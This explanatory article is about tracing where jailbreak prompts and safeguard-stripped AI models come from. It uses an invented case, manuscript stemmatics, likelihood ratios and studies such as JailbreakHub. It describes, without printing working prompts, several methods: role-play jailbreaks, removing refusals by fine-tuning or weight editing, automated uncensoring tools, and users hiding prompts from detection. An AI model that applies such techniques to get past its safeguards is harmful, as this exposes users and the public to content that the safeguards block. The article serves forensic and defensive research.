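# Tracing where jailbreaks and derived AI models come from and how they spread

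## What is being traced, and why does it matter whether it was copied?

Research on AI provenance tries to establish where a prompt, technique or model came from and how it reached the place where someone found it. The question comes up because the same things appear in several places. A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards soon circulates among users of another, and a model altered to answer dangerous questions shows up on a second website under a new name. One party may have copied the other, both may have copied a third, or each may have come up with the same thing independently.

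A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the parameters that express how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect. The weights are stored as a file of numbers, often billions of them, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep it private and offer access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send queries to the model.

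People use a deployment, which is a model offered with an interface, settings and usually a system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of an instruction to act as a helpful and concise financial assistant. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and may put filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what those safeguards should block. NIST connects many such weaknesses to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

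In an invented example, a company publishes the weights of a model called Tarn, which refuses to explain how to make weapons. Weeks later, a user of a model-sharing site uploads Tarn-Free, describing it as Tarn without the refusals. Then a chatbot called NightDesk appears on a messaging app, and a start-up begins selling access to Corvid, a model it claims to have trained from scratch. All three answer the questions that Tarn refuses, and all three give the same wrong year for a well-known industrial accident. They could be one altered model under three names, or their relationship could be more complicated.

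### Making one model from another

Training a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so many developers start from someone else's. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the file is smaller and the model can run on a laptop. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" without copying the teacher's weights. People typically remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or editing its weights directly, and either method could have produced Tarn-Free.

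Papers differ on whether a distilled model counts as a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counted a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights; sharing architecture or code was not enough. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes a way of recognising related models from their answers, puts distilled models in the same family as fine-tuned, merged and quantised ones. The broader definition suits tracing better because a capability can pass between models through answers as well as weights.

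Tarn-Free has thousands of real counterparts. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, between January 2024 and March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models, an average of 2.4 per original. The repackagings were very unevenly distributed, and other people had repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times. These are counts of uploads, so they may include the same weights twice. A language model sorted the uploads, and no human checked its accuracy.

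Ordinary model families also grow large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) inferred family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantisations.

Such trees are based on what uploaders chose to write down. The networking company Cisco, which publishes a tool for comparing models, warns that people can fake documentation or remove details from it, and can present a modified copy as a model trained from scratch. Corvid's start-up may have done that. Commercial products can also have mixed ancestry. Cisco mentions Composer 2, a model from the coding-software company Cursor, which drew partly on another developer's model, Kimi 2.5.

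### Wording, technique, weights and behaviour

Four separate things might link Tarn-Free, NightDesk and Corvid, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others. The first is the wording of a prompt, which people paste from forum to forum, typing errors included. The second is the technique behind the wording, such as wrapping a forbidden request in a role play. A technique can spread without any shared wording, because anyone who understands it can write a new prompt in another language. The third is a model's weights, which travel as a file, by download or by theft. The fourth is a behaviour or capability, meaning what the model does when someone uses it, such as answering questions about weapons or getting one date wrong.

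Behaviour is the hardest of the four to interpret because the same behaviour can have many causes. NightDesk might answer weapons questions because it runs Tarn-Free's weights, or because it runs the ordinary Tarn with a jailbreak in its system prompt. In the second case, the weights would match Tarn's exactly, and the copy worth tracing would be the prompt. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats identifying a chatbot's base model and recognising its system prompt as separate tasks.

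### Three explanations of a resemblance

Copying means that one party got the thing from the other, as when NightDesk's operator downloaded Tarn-Free. A common source means that both parties got it from a third. For example, the makers of Tarn-Free and Corvid might each have started from Tarn without seeing the other's work. Independent rediscovery means that nothing passed between them. Corvid's start-up could have trained its own model, skipped the stage that teaches refusal, and arrived at similar answers.

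More than one of these can be true at once. Corvid might combine copied weights with a method of removing safeguards that its makers developed themselves. Or its weights might be entirely its own, while the wrong year comes from a web page in both companies' training data.

Shared training data can produce a closer resemblance between models than descent does. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 knowledge probes and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the tokens favoured by the models' internal states overlapped. Models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48, fine-tunes of a shared base scored 0.39, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22. Part of the gap came from shared vocabulary, and after a correction for that, the first two scores were 0.35 and 0.33. Even scores this close make it hard to infer copying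 from resemblance alone. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that separately trained models can behave more like each other than real derivatives do, if their training data are similar.

Models can also be similar because they share a component or were made with the same tool. Cisco notes that StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, although neither took weights from the other. 10a Labs counted altered models and found that 132 originals in November 2025, or 55.5 per cent of that month's output, were made with a single automated tool. Two models made with that tool may carry the same kind of alteration even if their makers had never heard of each other.

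### What depends on the answer

Suppose a security audit finds a flaw in Tarn. Corvid's customers have a reason to test for the same flaw if Corvid descends from Tarn; otherwise, they can probably spend their time elsewhere. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes an organisation that must work out which of its models come from a faulty parent before it can withdraw, retrain or harden them. The developer of a closed model can repair it centrally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, so somebody has to find those developers first.

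Descent is only a guide to where to look. A derivative may have lost its parent's flaw or gained new ones. According to the same framework, fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

The answer also affects whether closing a channel would stop the spread. If NightDesk and a dozen similar chatbots all took their weights from the Tarn-Free upload, removing that upload early might have prevented them, but removing it late does much less. 10a Labs argues that compressed copies persist under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites even if the original is removed. It sees more potential in acting against the redistributors, since three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs' data end before then, so they cannot be used to test this argument.

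If people are instead making such models themselves, there is no channel to close. The number of original models produced each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after the automated tool came out, and someone who can alter a model with one command has little need for anyone else's copy.

Finally, whether a model was copied affects what its developer is responsible for. Licences place conditions on derived models; Kuditipudi and colleagues cite Meta's requirement that products using its model carry the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". If Corvid is a fine-tuned Tarn, the start-up behind it has misled its customers and may have broken Tarn's licence. If the two models are alike because they were trained on the same web text, the start-up has done neither, though it is still responsible for what Corvid tells people.

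### What an investigator can see

How confidently someone can choose between the explanations depends on their access. The five levels of access below reveal different information, and each fits a different situation in the invented case.

| Access | What the investigator sees | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All parameters, and the model's internal states as it runs | Tarn-Free, which anyone can download |
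| Queries with token probabilities | Answers to chosen prompts, with the probability of each token | Corvid, if the start-up's API returns them |
| Queries with text only | Answers to chosen prompts | NightDesk |
| Observed text only | Text that the model wrote in reply to unknown prompts | Screenshots of NightDesk on a forum |
| Provider's logs | Which account sent which prompt, and when | Records inside the start-up that runs Corvid |

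Researchers call a test white-box if it uses the model's weights and black-box if it uses queries. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), white-box access also includes the architecture and the model's intermediate computations. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), white-box tests are more reliable because the weights stay fixed while answers vary between attempts.

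The two kinds of query aren't sharply distinct, because an investigator who sees only text can estimate the missing probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, though this takes more queries. An investigator who has only screenshots can't do this. Logs can show a prompt moving from one account to another, but they contain no direct evidence of whose weights a model uses.

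Access to the source model also matters. The test that Kuditipudi and colleagues propose needs a record of the order in which the source model was trained on its examples. Tarn's developer would have this record, but an outside investigator would have it only if the developer had published it.

### How to read a test's accuracy

A test of descent typically produces a score, and someone sets a threshold above which a suspect model counts as related. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, 100 of which descend from Tarn, and the test flags 85 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real derivatives that the test flags, here 85 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that it flags, here 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged models that are derivatives, here 85 out of 94, or about 90 per cent.

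Precision depends on what share of the models searched are derivatives. If there are only 20 derivatives among 10,000 unrelated models, the same test correctly flags 17 of them but wrongly flags about 100 others, and precision falls to roughly 15 per cent. The 90 to 95 per cent precision that Nikolić and colleagues report for their own test sets therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a search of all of Hugging Face.

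AUC, the area under the curve, doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.9 means the related pair scores higher nine times in ten. AUC can make a test look better than it would be in practice, because it includes thresholds too lax for a careful accusation. *SetPrint* (2026), which presents a black-box method, therefore also reports the true positive rate when the false positive rate is at most 1 per cent.

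A p-value is the probability of a match at least as strong as the observed one if the suspect model were unrelated. At a p-value of 0.01, about one unrelated model in a hundred would match that closely. The p-value is not the probability that the suspect is unrelated. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely, since twenty tests of unrelated models at the usual cut-off of 0.05 will give one false alarm on average. Nikolić and colleagues lower the cut-off to allow for this.

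The meaning of a test result also depends on how the test defines "unrelated". Nikolić and colleagues test whether the suspect model agrees with the supposed parent more often than with a set of control models. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but similar training data could still produce one. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether the suspect is independent of one particular training run, so a model that learned from the same data in a different random order would count as independent.

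According to Nikolić and colleagues, a false positive can lead to legal action or make a team retrain a sound model from a new parent, while a false negative leaves a flawed derivative in use.

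## How can copying be told apart from independent rediscovery?

Scholars who edit ancient texts faced this problem long before computers. Many old works survive only in handwritten copies, and most of the copies between these and the original are lost. To work out which surviving manuscript descends from which, editors use a method called stemmatics. They compare the manuscripts passage by passage and note differences in wording, such as a missing line or two phrases in reverse order. Then they draw a family tree, called a stemma, that accounts for the differences.

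### Why errors count for more than correct answers

When two manuscripts agree on the correct text, an editor has little evidence of copying, because any careful scribe would have written the same. Shared errors are more informative. If both manuscripts leave out the same line in the middle of a speech, two scribes are unlikely to have dropped it separately. Probably one copied the other, or both worked from an earlier copy that already lacked the line. But some errors are easy to make independently. Where two nearby lines end in the same word, a scribe's eye can jump from one to the other, so several scribes may each lose the same line.

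*Stemma*, which takes its name from this method, applies the principle to language models. It treats models as manuscripts, test questions as passages and answers as readings. An answer is weaker evidence of copying the more easily unrelated models could reach it, so *Stemma* discards every question that the source model answers correctly. Unrelated models can also share a wrong answer when a question is ambiguous, the official answer is mistaken or a wrong option is plausible. *Stemma* therefore tests an unrelated model on the same questions and favours those on which that model rarely gives the source's answer. The first step alone raised the AUC from 0.75, with 40 questions picked at random, to 0.84, with 40 picked from those the source model got wrong.

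The same check applies to the wrong year that Tarn-Free, NightDesk and Corvid all give for an industrial accident. If an investigator asks a dozen unrelated models and half of them give that year, the shared mistake is very weak evidence of copying, but if none of them do, it's worth pursuing.

The analogy with manuscript copying works better for prompts than for models. A scribe usually copied from one manuscript, and someone who pastes a prompt usually copies from one version. A model learns from billions of pages, many of which other developers have also used, so two models can share an error without one having got it from the other.

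### Putting a number on the resemblance

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence fits both equally well.

Suppose that NightDesk's system prompt resembles a prompt on a public forum. Both use the same invented name for a character, misspell the same word, and contain a numbered list that jumps from 3 to 5. Suppose also that each of these details occurs in 1 per cent of independently written prompts, and that someone who copies a prompt keeps each detail 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for each detail is then 0.80 / 0.01 = 80.

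If the details are independent, their probabilities multiply. A copy keeps all three with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent. An independently written prompt has all three with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The first probability is 80 cubed, or 512,000, times the second.

A missing detail is evidence against copying. A copy lacks a given detail 20 per cent of the time and an independent prompt lacks it 99 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 0.2. If the two prompts shared only two of the three details, the total would be 80 × 80 × 0.2, or about 1,300. The same arithmetic explains why correct readings are nearly useless to an editor. Something that appears in 90 per cent of independent prompts and 95 per cent of copies has a ratio of 1.06.

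To get the odds that someone copied, the investigator multiplies the ratio by the starting odds, which are based on everything known before the comparison. The ratio alone is not the probability of copying. If copying first seemed a thousand times less likely than independent writing, a ratio of 512,000 makes the odds 512 to 1 in favour of copying. The starting odds should be lower still if the investigator found the match by searching through thousands of prompts.

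This calculation depends on the 1 per cent figure and on the details being independent, and either assumption could be wrong. The table below changes only the assumption about independent prompts, so copies still keep all three details 51.2 per cent of the time.

| How the details occur in independent prompts | Chance of all three together | Likelihood ratio | Odds of copying, starting from 1 to 1,000 |
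|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent of each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 512,000 | 512 to 1 |
| 5% each, independent of each other | 1 in 8,000 | 4,096 | 4 to 1 |
| First in 1%; each of the others in half of the prompts that have the first | 1 in 400 | 205 | 1 to 5 |
| All three always together, in 1% | 1 in 100 | 51 | 1 to 20 |

If the details are dependent, independent writing can still be the likelier explanation, even though the three matches look just as striking. Dependence is easy to overlook. The name and the odd list might both come from a template that many people have seen. Or two people might have asked the same chatbot to draft their prompts and received the same "invented" name.

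The 1 per cent figure is also hard to establish. An investigator who reads 300 independently written prompts and finds no instance of the misspelling still can't exclude a rate of 1 per cent, since that rate would produce such a sample about one time in twenty. Prompts collected from the internet also include many copies, which make a copied detail look more common than it is among independent authors and so lower the ratio.

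### Copying or a common source

The figure of 512,000 compares copying only with coincidence. Suppose NightDesk's operator never saw the forum, and both the operator and the forum user took their prompts from a private chat group. If the three details were already in the chat group's version, each had the same 80 per cent chance of reaching NightDesk. The probability of the match is again 51.2 per cent, so the likelihood ratio between direct copying and a common source is 1. Finding more details of this kind would leave the ratio at 1.

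A change that one party introduced can separate the two. Suppose the chat group's version turns up and has a final sentence that the forum version lacks. If NightDesk's prompt stops where the forum's does, its operator probably worked from the forum version or a copy of it. Using the earlier figures, a copy of the forum version would lack the ending 80 per cent of the time, and a prompt taken straight from the chat group would lack it 1 per cent of the time. The missing ending is therefore 80 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, whereas the other three details could not separate them. If NightDesk's prompt has the full ending, the forum was probably not its source, unless somebody restored the sentence.

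The same applies to models. Tarn-Free and Corvid may share hundreds of habits that both inherited from Tarn, but these can't show that Corvid came from Tarn-Free. An investigator would have to find something in Corvid that Tarn-Free's maker added and that Tarn lacks.

### How often people find the same thing independently

Companies record who reported each software flaw and when, so researchers have been able to measure how often different people find the same flaw separately. Two studies from 2017 reached quite different figures.

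*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider manipulate a computer) from the records of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Almost all were rated high or critical in severity. The study counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, which was true of 340, or 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. OpenSSL's rate of 3.5 per cent is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

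*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, used data on 207 exploits (methods of using vulnerabilities) from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group that finds vulnerabilities and keeps them secret. The researchers divided the data into periods of equal length. At the end of each period, they counted how many of the group's still-secret vulnerabilities had become public through someone else, then removed those before the next count. The median share was 5.7 per cent for one-year periods and 0.87 per cent for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40 per cent.

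| Share of flaws found again | Chrome | Android | Private group's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 90 days | 9.5% | 20.2% | 0.87% |
| Within a year | 10.2% | 21.9% | 5.7% |

Some of the gap arises because the studies differed in whom they counted as a second finder. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties, including an amateur and the company's own testing team. Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that one particular group had kept secret and someone else then made public. If a second secretive group found the same flaw and also kept quiet, their figures left it out. The blogger hboeck objected for this reason that the data cannot show how many of the flaws outsiders had discovered. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7 per cent is therefore better read as a minimum.

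The flaws were different too. The private group collected flaws for use in attacks, and about 60 per cent of them were in closed-source software, whose code outsiders cannot read, while the products Herr and colleagues studied were open-source. Less serious flaws also seem to attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9 per cent for the most severe category and 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two.

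The period of observation probably matters most for the 90-day figures. Herr and colleagues count rediscoveries from when somebody first reports a flaw to the company until, in effect, a fix comes out, because after that there is little reason to report it again. Later rediscoveries go unrecorded, so nearly all the duplicates in the data are early ones. This may be why the two studies differ by a factor of 11 to 23 at 90 days but only two to four at a year.

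An earlier version of the study by Herr and colleagues reported higher rediscovery rates. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that the team had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. After the team checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. Counts of uploaded altered models could be inflated in the same way, since one person with four accounts looks like four people who had the same idea.

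Rediscovery is also very uneven. Among the rediscovered flaws, about 20 per cent in Chrome and 30 per cent in Firefox and Android had more than one duplicate, and one flaw had eleven. Herr and colleagues suggest that these flaws may have been easier to find. These rates do not apply directly to jailbreaks, but rediscovery of jailbreaks is probably uneven too. Wrapping a forbidden request in a role play is an obvious idea, so two people who both do it have probably never been in contact. Two people are less likely to arrive independently at an elaborate technique with several unusual steps.

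### When everyone uses the same tools

The security list for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, received five to ten reports of flaws a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the network software HAProxy, gave these figures in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said that most of the reports were correct, and that for the first time there were duplicates every day, from people using the same or slightly different AI tools.

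In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). A version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people who find a flaw with AI to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day.

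One contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a public mailing list discussion, had seen little sign of duplicates, however. They had reported a dozen or so flaws to one large project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. This is one person's experience with one project, but the maintainers' accounts are also impressions, and none gives the share of reports that were duplicates.

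The number of reports alone would produce some of the duplication. If reporters pick at random from a fixed set of flaws, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. By Tarreau's figures, reports increased roughly twentyfold, which would mean about 400 times as many matching pairs even if every reporter used a different method. Similar tools would produce more matches by steering people towards the same flaws.

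An AI tool could also leak a secret flaw from one user to another, if a company trained its model on the first user's conversation about it. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman considers this unlikely, because Linux developers keep a reported flaw secret for at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. He thinks AI has simply made flaws much easier to find.

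Two people who find the same flaw with the same scanner share a method, but neither got the flaw from the other. Herr and colleagues count such cases as rediscovery, and that seems right for tracing too, as long as the investigator allows for how likely the tool makes a match. Running the tool again is one way to estimate this. The official Linux kernel documentation similarly treats a flaw as trivial to discover if anyone could find it again with a widely available scanner. For jailbreaks, an investigator could ask several popular chatbots to write a role-play prompt from scratch. If the suspicious character name keeps appearing, the 1 per cent in the worked example was far too low.

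### What dates and contact add

Dates can rule out some explanations. If Corvid was on sale before anyone outside Tarn's developer could obtain Tarn's weights, the start-up did not make Corvid from the public release. The starting odds of copying should be higher for a prompt posted on a public forum, where thousands of people could have copied it, than for one shared in a closed chat group, where only a few could have. Direct evidence of contact, such as a log of NightDesk's operator downloading Tarn-Free, can be stronger evidence than any number of shared details, although it does not prove that the operator used the model.

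The date something first appears in public is only the latest date it could have been made. In Ablon's data, the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. By her estimate, a quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Anyone who dated these flaws by when they became public would have been years off and credited the wrong people.

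Herr and colleagues describe a flaw in Chrome that one outsider reported on 21 March 2012 and another on 28 March. On 4 April, a member of Chrome's security team noted that Google had also found it internally. Herr and colleagues counted only flaws with more than one recorded reporter, so they would have missed this rediscovery without the second outsider's report. Records can also leave out a finder entirely. A researcher at Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits only the Google researcher.

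The oldest surviving copy of a jailbreak prompt or altered model may not be the original. A prompt may circulate in a private group for months before someone posts it, and a moderator may delete the first public copy before any researcher sees it. Similarly, the oldest surviving copy of Tarn-Free on a model-sharing site may be a repackaging of an upload that has since disappeared.

A short gap between two appearances does not prove copying, because independent discoveries also cluster in time. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries recorded within a year came in the first month after the original report. For Chrome, the first week was the most common time. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for a little over two years when two groups found it almost simultaneously. Some of the clustering is artificial, since reports stop once there is a fix. But some is probably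 real, because people tend to search when there is something new to search, and hundreds will start testing Tarn on the day it comes out.

Contact can also be partial. Herr and colleagues give the example of Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, two well-known researchers who had been finding flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following their work knew the scanner was a promising place to look, even without knowing what the flaws were. People who then found other flaws in it had not copied the two researchers, but they weren't fully independent either. A rumour that role play works on Tarn could have the same effect. The idea would have spread between people, but every prompt based on it could still be original.

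### Why unrelated models fail alike

Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, so a mistake on a popular page can end up in all of the models. Wu and colleagues found that models trained independently on identical data can resemble each other more than fine-tunes of a shared base do. Developers also use similar methods to teach refusal, so their safeguards may have similar gaps.

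A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when unrelated models tend to make the same error, as a multiple-choice test can show. Suppose that each question has three wrong options, and that when a source and its derivative both answer wrongly, they choose the same option 80 per cent of the time. If unrelated models choose among the wrong options at random, they match the source's error a third of the time. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.33, or 2.4, and ten independent matches give about 6,300. If instead each question has one tempting wrong option, which 70 per cent of unrelated models choose when they go wrong, a match on that option has a ratio of only 1.14, and ten independent matches give less than 4.

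Models may have more in common than particular mistakes. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, models trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world internally in the same way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used a similarity measure from the work that proposed this hypothesis. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open-weight models and checked how far each pair of models agreed on which prompts were most alike. In general, the more similar two models are by this measure, the more likely it is that a jailbreak that works well on one will also work on the other. The models came from only three families, so some of the similar pairs were also related by descent. But the measure does not show why two models are similar, and shared training data could make them similar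 just as shared weights could.

A jailbreak that works on many models therefore doesn't prove that anything has spread between them. Suppose a prompt written for Tarn also works on Corvid. If it works on eight out of ten unrelated models of similar ability, its success on Corvid favours descent by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If it works on only one in ten, the ratio could be as high as 10, which is still much lower than the 80 from a single rare misspelling.

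Success on many models also doesn't show that people passed the prompt around. If a technique works almost everywhere, more people will find it on their own. People also tend to keep and share the prompts that work, and these may look alike because only a few approaches succeed. Shared features that make prompts effective are therefore poor evidence of copying. A shared misspelling or skipped number is much better evidence because it doesn't help the prompt work.

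## How is the spread of jailbreak prompts reconstructed?

An investigator can compare two prompts by hand, but tracing prompts across the internet requires comparing thousands automatically. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report what they call the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. The prompts date from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023, so people may share prompts differently now.

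The team collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources and classed 1,405 of them, or 9.3 per cent, as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users to identify them. The team calls the collection and the tools for analysing it JailbreakHub.

| Platform | Sources | Jailbreak prompts | How the team recognised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 425 | Users' tags, or posting in a forum devoted to jailbreaks |
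| Discord | 6 servers | 469 | Users' tags |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 sites | 509 | Users' tags, the word "jailbreak", or posting on a site devoted to jailbreaks |
| Published datasets | 2 datasets | 2 | Two of the researchers read the prompts |

As a check, three people labelled 400 randomly chosen prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement. This score doesn't measure how often the users' tags were right.

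### From prompts to groups

Shen and colleagues used the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, to find prompts that share text. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, turning "grey lamp" into "gray lamps" takes two edits. A common way to convert the distance into a similarity score is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. The score in this example is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

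The 1,405 prompts form 986,310 pairs. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept 0.457 per cent of the pairs, or about 4,500 links. They chose this threshold after looking at the distribution of similarity scores.

The links form a network, which the team divided into groups with the Louvain algorithm. It moves prompts between groups to increase modularity, which is high when far more links fall inside groups than random linking would produce. The result was 131 groups with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms gave between 127 and 140 groups, so the number hardly depends on the choice of algorithm. But this comparison doesn't test the threshold, because all four algorithms divided the same network.

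Two prompts can be in the same group even if they have little text in common. If someone edits prompt A into B, and someone else edits B into C, A and C can be connected through B. This is useful for following a prompt through many revisions. But a post that combines two unrelated prompts can also connect their groups, even though neither prompt's author copied the other.

### Where the groups appeared first

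Shen and colleagues then compared the earliest date for each group on each platform. Groups generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The oldest large group first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later.

One group of prompts took much longer to leave Discord, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. The delay suggests that users were holding the prompts back. The researchers also read the comments on Discord and found people explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

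About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these averaged two sources and two accounts over 42 days. The larger groups averaged seven sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share effective prompts more widely and keep revising them. That is plausible, but a group with 30 prompts would tend to cover more sources and a longer period than a group with three, even if the prompts in both worked equally well. The threshold may also have split some large families into several small groups.

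Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active was a Discord account that shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days. These accounts are obvious places to look for a prompt's origin, though the person who posts a prompt may not have written it.

### What first-seen dates can prove

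Prompts appeared on websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit and Discord, which suggests that they spread from those platforms to websites. But a platform with more copies will also tend to have the earliest copy, even if the prompts didn't spread from there.

Suppose a group contains ten prompts, seven on Reddit or Discord and three on websites, all posted at random times over 200 days. The earliest of *n* random dates in that period falls on average after 200 / (*n* + 1) days, so the first of the seven is expected on day 25 and the first of the three on day 50. The websites seem to lag by 25 days, although the dates were random. With 30 prompts in the same proportions, the expected gap is still 11 days.

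These proportions are realistic, because Reddit and Discord supplied 62 to 100 per cent of the jailbreak prompts each month until August 2023. So at least part of the 23-day lag could come from the unequal numbers of prompts from each platform. Shuffling the platform labels among each group's dates many times would show how often a lag of 23 days appears by chance.

Private channels cause a different problem. Suppose someone shares a prompt in a private chat on 1 March. One member posts it on a website on 10 March, and another posts it on a public Discord server on 2 April. A researcher who can't see the private chat will conclude that the prompt spread from the website to Discord, even though both copies came from the private chat.

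Shen and colleagues had access to only a small part of Discord. They searched a public directory for servers associated with "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 with the most members, and used the six that had channels for collecting prompts. The first Discord date they give for a prompt is therefore the date it first appeared in those channels. They may have missed earlier posts in groups like the one whose users asked for secrecy, because the people who most want to hide a prompt are the least likely to post it where researchers are looking.

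From September 2023, more groups of jailbreak prompts also appeared first on websites instead of Reddit or Discord, and websites supplied more than 75 per cent of each month's prompts. Two of the newest large groups appeared only on FlowGPT, which supplied 405 of the 509 website prompts.

Some of this shift may reflect what FlowGPT's users called a jailbreak. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, a larger set than the 1,405 in the original analysis. They kept only universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, and this left about 900. Among the prompts they excluded were 1,036 role-play scenarios written for a single purpose, all from FlowGPT. Such prompts may count as jailbreaks under a broader definition, but their growth on FlowGPT isn't evidence that the older kind of prompt had moved there.

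### Copies that the comparison misses

Edit distance works best when people copy a text and change a few words. If someone translates a prompt into another language, almost every character changes, so the method treats the translation as unrelated. A thorough paraphrase can also fall below the threshold. The method also can't follow a technique that spreads without shared wording. The 131 groups are therefore groups of similarly worded prompts, and a single technique could appear in many of them.

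A similarity threshold can miss an exact copy of a prompt if someone adds enough text to it, depending on how similarity is calculated. Suppose a 1,000-character prompt contains an exact copy of a 400-character one. The edit distance is 600. Dividing that by the length of the longer text gives a similarity of 1 − 600/1,000, or 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the copy. Some programs divide by the combined length of the two texts instead, which gives 1 − 600/1,400, or about 0.57, and the same threshold catches it.

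Researchers can test a threshold by having people read the pairs on either side of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this in *What Victims Take Away* (2026) with texts from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. The texts are prompt injections, inputs that get a model to ignore its operator's instructions, so they are closely related to jailbreaks.

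Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of distinct five-character sequences found in both by the number found in either. They added a text to a family if it scored at least 0.6 against the family's first member. An assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study then read 130 pairs of texts, each pair from the same family, and judged all of them to be edited copies. In 98 per cent of these pairs, both texts used the same technique.

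The assistant also read 30 pairs that were in the same family at a threshold of 0.5 but in different families at 0.6. All 30 looked like edited copies too, so the stricter threshold had separated texts that belonged together. But only 73 per cent of these pairs used the same technique. A lower threshold therefore finds more copied text, but prompts in the same family are less likely to share a technique.

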